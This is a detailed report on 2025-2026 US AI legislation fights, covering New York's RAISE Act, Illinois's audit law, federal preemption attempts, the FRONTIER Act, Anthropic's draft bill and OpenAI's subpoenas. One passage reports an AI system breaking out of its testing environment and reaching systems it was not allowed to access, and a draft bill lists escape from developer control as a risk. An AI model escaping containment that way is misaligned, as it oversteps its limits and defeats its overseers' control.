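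Two of the four demands, whistleblower protections and an audit clause, were dropped before the legislature voted. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Bores's office thought state labour law already protected most whistleblowers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says legislators quietly removed the audit clause after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", but it does not identify who asked for the removal.

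The bill that passed in June 2025 was still stricter than SB 53 would be. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, whatever their revenue, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered "distilled" models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones.

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, fought the bill in Albany and online. New York's disclosure records show that it signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", including online petitions and the recruitment of local advocates. According to Transformer, the group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills, and its Google ads about RAISE were shown more than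 six million times. But the network and NetChoice, a technology trade group, failed to stop the bill in the legislature, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

### How Governor Hochul rewrote it

New York's governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" to a bill that has already passed. She signs the original, and the legislature then passes a second bill with the agreed changes. On 9 December 2025 Kathy Hochul sent the sponsors a version that crossed out all of RAISE and replaced it with text from SB 53. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into...*, quoted someone close to the talks who described the message as "Take it or leave it." Hochul did negotiate, however, and the two sides reached a deal ten days later.

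| | Passed in June | Hochul's December draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the heaviest duties | $100 million spent on computing | $500 million in yearly revenue | $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of unreasonably risky models | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Distilled models | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
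| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul's most important deletion was the ban on risky releases. Lobbyists for AI companies had been asking her to remove it, according to Finger Lakes Public Radio (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes her approval memo, in which she objected more generally that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk", although American courts routinely interpret such phrases.

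Accounts differ on who wanted the rest of the Californian text. Dayen reports that Tech:NYC, New York City's technology lobby, had said it wanted RAISE to look more like California's law. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC preferred some of RAISE's wording, and that Hochul went further than the group had asked. Both may be right, since a lobby can prefer one law overall but dislike some of its clauses.

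The rewrite dropped the clause on distilled models, and no public request explains why. The sponsors had included it partly to reach Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The revenue test also favours Chinese developers, which tend to earn less. This is hard to reconcile with the industry's argument that state laws would help China to win. One of Lapowsky's sources said the rewrite had "let China off the hook".

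Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed RAISE, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking Bores and the bill in the week Hochul sent her draft, and one person who had seen the draft guessed that the super PAC had scared her. But Bores had also held a fundraiser for Hochul, which raised $250,000. Her office said donations have no effect on her decisions. The timing proves little because both sides were raising money for her, and some of Dayen's sources thought she had delayed her decision to collect money from both.

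Hochul had other reasons to copy California. She faced re-election in 2026, and she had invested state money in AI computing. SB 53 became law three months after the legislature passed RAISE, so she could copy it when the legislature could not. Matching laws in two large states would also look more like a national standard when Trump was about to sign his order against state AI rules.

Legislators won back more than the 72-hour deadline. In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state Senate, called the result the strongest law in the country. Developers must report an incident once they reasonably believe it has happened, and must explain "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will oversee them.

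The department's power to write further rules may be the most valuable of these gains, because it lets the department demand more information from companies without another vote in the legislature. California's law gives no agency such broad authority. But the largest developers already have to publish safety plans in California, so much of what New York requires is not new to them.

Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

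### Illinois brings back the audit

In early 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded AI developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. The protection would have applied if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and backed a rival bill on safety plans and children's safety. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators draft stricter liability bills, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible".

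By the summer both companies supported a third bill, Illinois's SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the California and New York laws, with a few additions. The main addition is an annual independent audit, which Newsom had vetoed and New York's legislators had dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

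*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor, the policy director of Secure AI, a group in the safety network, was one of the advocates who helped shape the bill. Secure AI had also co-sponsored SB 53, which helps to explain how similar language reached a third state.

Wisor also acknowledged the audit's main limitation. The audit checks whether a company followed its own plan, so a company could pass with a poor plan and a dangerous model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that some existing plans are too vague to audit, with promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

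OpenAI had a practical reason to support SB 315, even though its president helps fund a super PAC that attacked RAISE. Its representative told Illinois senators that matching state laws could create a "de facto national direction of travel". Complying with similar laws also costs less than complying with different ones. SB 315 also prevents cities and counties from passing their own AI rules. OpenAI had earlier opposed SB 1047, which threatened developers with much larger penalties.

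### Unions, voters and the companies' choices

Unions supported SB 1047, and labour groups backed RAISE. Democrats with close ties to labour control both legislatures, so this support probably made it easier for legislators to vote yes. It evidently wasn't decisive for the governors, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul removed much of RAISE.

Public opinion seems to have worked in a similar way. Supporters of RAISE cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it. But few people choose a governor based on reporting deadlines for frontier developers, and a governor who signs a weaker bill can still claim to have acted, as Hochul did when she told voters that New York was "setting the national standard".

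The largest developers' positions match the outcomes better. Only one of them supported SB 1047, and cautiously, and Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 by the time it reached him, and he signed it. In Illinois, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and another technology trade association opposed the audits, as some of the same groups had opposed RAISE. But this time OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted no. The two companies' support may have been decisive, though Pritzker was also more willing than Hochul to challenge the industry, and by then two other states had shown that developers could tolerate most of the duties.

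## The fight in Washington over overriding state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws, so companies and investors who lost in Sacramento or Springfield could still win in Washington. Since May 2025 Republican leaders have tried to stop state AI rules through a budget bill, a defence bill and an executive order, and members of both parties have drafted bills that would replace some of those rules with federal ones. Congress has passed none of these proposals. In 2025 the states would have received nothing in return for giving up their laws, but by July 2026 the leading House bill offered federally licensed audits of the largest developers.

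### A ten-year freeze in the budget bill

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules to Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. The committee exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. It proposed no federal rules to replace the blocked state and local laws, an approach the policy analyst Anton Leicht calls "empty" preemption in *Failing the Future*.

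The House passed the budget bill by a single vote, so one switched vote could have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for it and then said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz took up the effort to override state AI laws, with support from David Sacks and the largest technology companies. Anthropic disagreed, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, used a New York Times essay on 5 June to ask Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state law for a decade, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported.

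Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it normally needs to end debate. Only provisions that affect the budget qualify, so a plain ban on state AI laws would not. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure. Democrats warned that the wording could also endanger states' shares of an existing $42 billion broadband programme.

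The main private bargain was between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state protects singers from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June they agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, provided those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety advocates and MAGA populists attacked the deal, partly because that condition could have cancelled out the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned it the next day. In the early hours of 1 July, she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell moved to strike the moratorium, and the Senate, including Cruz, agreed by 99 votes to 1.

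The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Democrats had 47 votes and needed only four Republicans to win. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters had nothing to gain by going on record for an unpopular measure that was going to lose. In *The Devil You Know*, an essay from that autumn, Leicht thinks the tech right gave up early for the same reason, since it does best on issues few voters notice and the moratorium had become too visible.

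### Who can claim the victory

A large coalition opposed the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it, and so did more than 260 state legislators. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to drop it. Unions, artists' organisations and child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media campaigned against it. Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley opposed it from inside Trump's movement. Opponents from the safety network included Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Future of Life Institute.

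Cruz's concessions are the best evidence of whose opposition mattered. He offered exemptions for laws protecting children and artists, but none for laws on catastrophic risk. Negotiators make concessions to people whose votes they need, and Cruz evidently didn't think he needed the votes of senators worried about rogue AI. The governors and attorneys general had a separate reason to object, because Congress was proposing to take away their powers.

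The EA-linked groups probably deserve a modest share of the credit. They had staff who worked on AI policy full time, and if publicity killed the moratorium, as Leicht suggests, everyone who helped publicise it contributed. But the coalition would very likely have won without them. Republican support was almost indispensable, and the Republicans involved mostly talked about children, creators and states' rights.

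### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again that November with the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering preemption, and Trump demanded a single federal standard the next day. The defence bill was not subject to the budget rules, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from Democrats.

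Party leaders never published a text, so it is hard to judge what they were offering. They reportedly discussed adding child-safety measures to attract votes. Opponents had kept their lists from the summer, and 36 attorneys general signed a new letter within days. Republicans including Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also objected. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for the measure.

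Negotiators also removed the GAIN AI Act, a chip-export measure that many safety advocates favoured, so each network lost a provision it wanted in the bill. There is no public evidence that anyone agreed to drop one in exchange for dropping the other.

### How Trump's executive order works

Trump signed his order on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order directs federal agencies to make state AI laws harder to enforce or more expensive to keep.

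| Method | What the order tells agencies to do | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws, for example as burdens on interstate commerce | In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that affected farmers across the country |
| Broadband money | The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws and withholds leftover broadband grants from those states | Congress created the grants without mentioning AI |
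| Other grants | Agencies consider making states promise not to enforce such laws | Agencies generally need authority from Congress to add conditions |
| Federal standards | The Federal Communications Commission considers a disclosure rule, and the Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deception overrides state law | Neither agency has clear power over how companies develop AI |

Under the order, Sacks and Michael Kratsios also had to draft a law for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and governments' own purchases of AI. Laws on catastrophic risk were again not among the exceptions. The draft of the order that leaked in November had no such exceptions at all, so the critics had won some concessions.

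Despite the order, Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and JB Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law the following July. The order may still have discouraged legislators from introducing other bills, though this is hard to detect. Leicht also reports that the White House repeatedly pressed state legislatures not to pass AI laws. By April 2026 he regarded the domestic contest as a draw, with no moratorium and no substantial federal regulation. He thought this was a poor result for a party that controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress.

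### Mythos and the Fable order

Early in 2026 the accelerationists stopped asking for a moratorium and began advocating a "national framework". Leicht gave them some credit for the change but noted that the White House framework's author still advertised it as a way to stop a "patchwork" of state laws.

Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, moved the administration further. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift among senior officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. Some considered compulsory licences like those required for new drugs. Such licensing would have gone further than any of the state laws that Trump's order attacked.

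Sacks and others reportedly talked Trump out of a stronger order in May, and the one he signed at the start of June was much milder. It set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the day after the signing, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

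On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class. Anthropic couldn't serve the public while excluding all foreign nationals, so in practice it had to withdraw the model. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who calls himself "an AI safety guy", objects that officials improvised a licensing system from powers that Congress granted for other purposes, and gave the company no due process. He takes no firm view on whether the danger justified the restriction.

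The episode gave both networks a reason to want a statute. Safety advocates saw that the government had no proper procedure for dealing with a dangerous model, and companies learned that without one, a few officials could shut down a flagship product overnight.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that she came to support the bill because of Mythos.

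Under the proposal, frontier developers would publish safety plans and report serious incidents, much as California requires. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal body that tests models, would become a regulator with $100 million a year and the power to license outside auditors. In return, states would lose for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating" AI development.

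Bullock called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but still concluded that Congress should reject it as written. He mainly praised the auditing section. Illinois lets developers pick and pay their auditors, and he expects those auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal regulator could set minimum standards and revoke an auditor's licence. It could also specify what a safety plan must contain, whereas California's law, he says, lets Elon Musk's company xAI comply with a "barebones" document.

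His objection to preemption depends on how courts would interpret the words "specifically regulating". A court could read them narrowly, so that only state laws openly aimed at AI development would be preempted. But courts have often looked at what a law does instead of how legislators labelled it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law didn't let states do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots and children might be preempted if a company could obey it only by changing how it trains its model.

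Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas's AI law, including a ban on developing systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He worried even more about laws that states had not yet written, because legislators might want much stronger rules in 2027 or 2028 and the draft would stop them from acting.

Others disliked the draft for simpler reasons. House Democrats' AI commission said it did not "meet the enormity of the moment", and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some companies also opposed it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected it to fail in committee. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the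 power to block dangerous AI deployments* described talks in Congress that month about a rival bargain, trading preemption for online safety legislation, which would appeal to Blackburn's allies but give the safety network little.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill built from the draft's sections on catastrophic risk. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

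The bill incorporates several of the critics' points. It would replace state rules on transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risks, which is close to the like-for-like exchange that Bullock had called a reasonable compromise. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. The largest developers would also undergo an annual compliance audit, publish a redacted report and send it to any state attorney general who opts in, according to a summary by Representative Lori Trahan (2026).

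King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the organisations licensed under the FRONTIER Act, unlike Illinois's auditors, would judge whether a company's safety plan is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. His endorsement is notable because the foundation is a right-of-centre think tank that generally favours fast technological progress. The sponsors also tied coverage to research spending, so the act could cover a laboratory that spends billions but sells too little to meet the revenue tests in the state laws.

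Safety advocates were fairly pleased. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now said the bill was imperfect but "the strongest federal frontier bill to date". ARI was less enthusiastic. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to preemption and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

The changes to the bill are better evidence of the safety network's influence than the 2025 vote. The sponsors say they took advice from researchers and civil society groups, and their changes match published requests from people in the network. They also cut the sections on schools and labour-market data, leaving the bill almost entirely about the network's main concern. But Mythos had done more than any advocate to persuade Trahan, and other critics of the June draft also wanted narrower preemption.

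The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. By then senators were negotiating a potentially stronger bill. Their draft would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The duty of care and the power to block models are close to what Gavin Newsom vetoed in California in 2024. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

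### The summer's incidents and the September accord

The week the FRONTIER Act was introduced, an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was not supposed to access. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited the breakout as the kind of event that companies should have to disclose. Knapp's statement mentions "OpenAI/Hugging Face", which is probably the same incident (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models). It also mentions an incident involving the Chinese model Kimi. More incidents followed, and employees of AI companies warned of disaster.

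Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for control over the speed of AI development. Sacks had accused Anthropic since 2025 of using fear to hold back competitors. A call for a slowdown could have the same aim, but a slowdown would also hurt Anthropic badly, since it was among the leading developers. In mid-September Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" and that developers should ensure their own products were safe.

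The White House took a position between the two. On 29 September, AI companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), an order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term that way.

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force is carrying out the accord under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting in October, it commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and human control of models, and told Emil Michael of the Defense Department to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

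On 3 December the task force set deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Bullock's worry about auditors competing to please their clients applies more strongly here, because no law lets anyone punish a company for hiring a lenient auditor.

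These commitments resemble what the safety network had long requested. The 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required outside audits and incident reports. But the commitments are voluntary, as Sacks and the investors preferred. Effective altruists had not won over the administration, whose officials were attacking them by name that same month. Frightening incidents and the companies' own anxiety explain the accord better than lobbying by either network.

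### Anthropic's confidential draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page draft never mentions Anthropic. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, soon confirmed that it came from the company. The draft was last edited on 29 September, the day of the accord.

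Anthropic's draft would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and would require independent evaluators to assess the most powerful ones every 180 days. The Commerce Department could also have a dangerous model suspended, but only through these steps:

1. Commerce finds a foreseeable and imminent risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control.
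2. It petitions a federal court in Washington and makes the case itself.
3. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and considers how a suspension would harm the developer, users and the public.
4. If Commerce wins, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noticed that it required the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. It would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so he thought it could make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law.

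The critics' preferred comparison was the FRONTIER Act:

| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Any "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Similar to FRONTIER, plus state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
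| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Need a federal licence | Register and certify themselves |

Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or define a safe model. Because the draft would override state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules, even though Anthropic expects AI to advance extremely fast. But Hashim says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, failures to contain a model and AI that automates AI research.

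In June Anthropic said that state rules should stand unless Congress adopted rules at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals, according to Quartz (2026). The draft fell short of that standard because it let evaluators certify themselves, a weaker system than the one already before the House.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's defence at length, and the defence has some merit. He said that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's ideas as legislative text, and that some members have deep reservations about passing a bill that doesn't limit regulation by either the states or the federal government. The damage thresholds came from California law. He also argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. Anthropic had good reason to think so,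 because it had lost Fable 5 to an improvised order in June and was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk.

Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI risk, accepts that officials might abuse such a power. He still wants the government to be able to suspend a model first and hold a quick hearing afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Under his proposal, Anthropic would have had a judge and a deadline in June, which would have spared it much of what went wrong. The proposal seems to address Cimino's concern about abuse better than Cimino's draft addresses the concern about speed.

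The two sides also read the draft differently. Cimino said the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, officials could repeat the June order whenever they thought the court procedure was too slow.

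Cimino conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough". Anthropic promised to rewrite it and make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The leak changed at least Anthropic's position. It also showed that EA-linked advocates would publicly attack the company with the closest ties to their movement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they act as its lobbyists.

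### The case for a deal

Leicht had argued to both networks for a bargain since the autumn of 2025. He endorsed a proposal by Dean Ball, who drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, to exchange federal preemption for rules on frontier safety.

He told the tech right that it had "soft power only" because it gave Trump experts, business contacts and money but very few voters, most of them in California, which Republicans wouldn't win. That had been enough while AI was obscure, but politicians would have more reason to listen to populists as voters began to worry about jobs, children and electricity prices. Attacking safety advocates was easy because no Republican senator belonged to their movement, but it used money and attention that the tech right needed elsewhere.

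He warned safety advocates that they might dislike whoever came next. Populists could slow the spread of useful AI without making frontier models any safer. A divided Republican Party also made it easier for outsiders to block bad bills and look for allies, an advantage they would lose if populists controlled both the White House's AI policy and the party in Congress.

In April 2026 Leicht argued again, more urgently, that accelerationists who oppose every rule will have no say in the eventual rules. He recommended a compromise soon after the midterms that included at least an active labour policy and third-party oversight, so that moderates in both parties would have something to defend in 2028. By July the FRONTIER Act included third-party oversight but no labour policy.

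Safety advocates' strongest objection is about timing. In October 2026 Hashim and Irwin called preemption without an equivalent federal standard "untenable", and Mowshowitz argued that the balance of power had shifted so much that he would now reject compromises he might once have accepted. Waiting makes sense for a side that expects its position to improve. But the tech right was tempted to wait for similar reasons in 2025, when some of its members thought they had all the leverage, and it would probably have got better terms then than it would now.

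Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department would make the federal rules a priority, because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock also worries that an inadequate federal deal might last indefinitely, since states pass AI laws far more easily than Congress does.

It's also doubtful that either network could persuade its own side to accept a deal. Cruz and Blackburn made one in June 2025, but it collapsed within a day because neither could speak for child-safety groups or for Bannon's audience. An agreement between investors and safety advocates would face the same opposition.

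Some of Leicht's predictions have held up better than others. The tech right did lose influence as AI became a bigger issue, but populists didn't take over when Sacks left. Trump eventually gave the AI post to Clayton, a Wall Street lawyer.

The best argument for a deal is now Bullock's, which draws on the Fable episode. Without a statute, the government will keep responding to dangerous models case by case, in secret and with whatever powers it can find. Advocates who reject every imperfect bill are keeping that system in place for now, even if they don't mean to.

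### Federal law in December 2026

No federal statute requires frontier developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report incidents, and none overrides the state laws that do. Trump's December 2025 order is still the main federal measure against those state laws. The accord's commitments are voluntary. The government can use export controls or other national security powers to stop a dangerous model, as it did in June, but Congress has never written a procedure specifically for doing so.

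On 1 December Amodei again urged Congress to regulate all frontier developers along the lines he proposes. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed, including the FRONTIER Act.

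## Subpoenas, leaked messages and staff revolts at AI companies

Lawsuits and leaks have exposed private documents, mostly from OpenAI, which employs people sympathetic to each network. The documents record some of these employees' arguments with one another and with their bosses.

### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of the think tank CSET. Greg Brockman lost the chairmanship the same day and resigned in protest. Microsoft offered to hire both men and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept, including Sutskever, who had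 changed his mind. Altman got his job back within five days, and of the four directors only D'Angelo kept his seat.

Commentators quickly described this as a battle in which effective altruists tried to rein in a company that was moving too fast and lost to accelerationists. That description had some basis. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The employees' letter also complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Few directors of an ordinary company would say that, though OpenAI's charter puts humanity's interests first.

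The sworn evidence points to a different cause for Altman's dismissal. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival, was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give him documents about the dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). That October Sutskever testified in the case that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. He began it by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Neither Sutskever nor Murati was known as an effective altruist.

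Toner had given her account on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he misled other directors to try to push her off the board.

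OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company published a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the previous directors, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also said Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The company never released the full report.

All of these people had something to protect. Toner's reputation had suffered, Sutskever had started a competing laboratory, and the new board had tied the company's future to Altman. Yet they agree that the old board had stopped trusting him, and disagree mainly about whether it was right. Sutskever weakened his case by admitting that he had relied heavily on what others told him.

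The best evidence for the popular story also comes from Sutskever's testimony. He said that in the days after the dismissal, the board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that Toner was the most supportive. But the merger was a proposal for what to do next, so it doesn't explain why four people with different backgrounds had voted to remove Altman.

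The story therefore gets the cause mostly wrong. It also misrepresents Altman, who had asked the Senate for an AI licensing agency six months earlier. Still, the directors could not easily separate safety from candour, because they depended on the chief executive for information when judging whether the company was acting safely. Directors with EA ties may also have been more willing than most to risk a very valuable company. The employees had a more ordinary reason to want Altman back, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

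### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Musk's lawsuit also let OpenAI issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring said they received them in 2025, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. Two were the Future of Life Institute and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. More is known about the demands on the other five:

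| Recipient | What it had done | What OpenAI wanted, apart from any links to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Supported some of Musk's arguments in court; co-sponsored SB 53 | All its funders; everything on SB 53 and on OpenAI's governance |
| The Midas Project | Published a critical dossier on OpenAI; organised an open letter | All its funders; everything on OpenAI's governance |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Campaigned against the restructuring | Everything on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a bill that might have barred the restructuring |
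| Ekō | Campaigned to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Everything on OpenAI's governance |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets | Everything on OpenAI's structure and governance |

The San Francisco Foundation is a local charity, and Ekō campaigns against corporate misconduct in general. The recipients had opposition to the restructuring in common, more than any tie to EA.

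*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode received two subpoenas in early August, one for the organisation and one for its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin waited until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling the full story, because he didn't want to distract from the bill.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the list of OpenAI's demands, so readers don't have to rely on Calvin, who plainly had an interest in making the company look bad. Mowshowitz transcribes all nine requests in *OpenAI #15* and attacks most of them. Seven concern Musk at least in part. The fifth is for every donor to Encode, with amounts and dates, and the sixth is for everything about OpenAI's governance. The seventh is for all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI",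 including any about coordination with Musk.

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a commercial competitor. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups kept dodging questions about who funded them, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether their backers owned stakes in its competitors.

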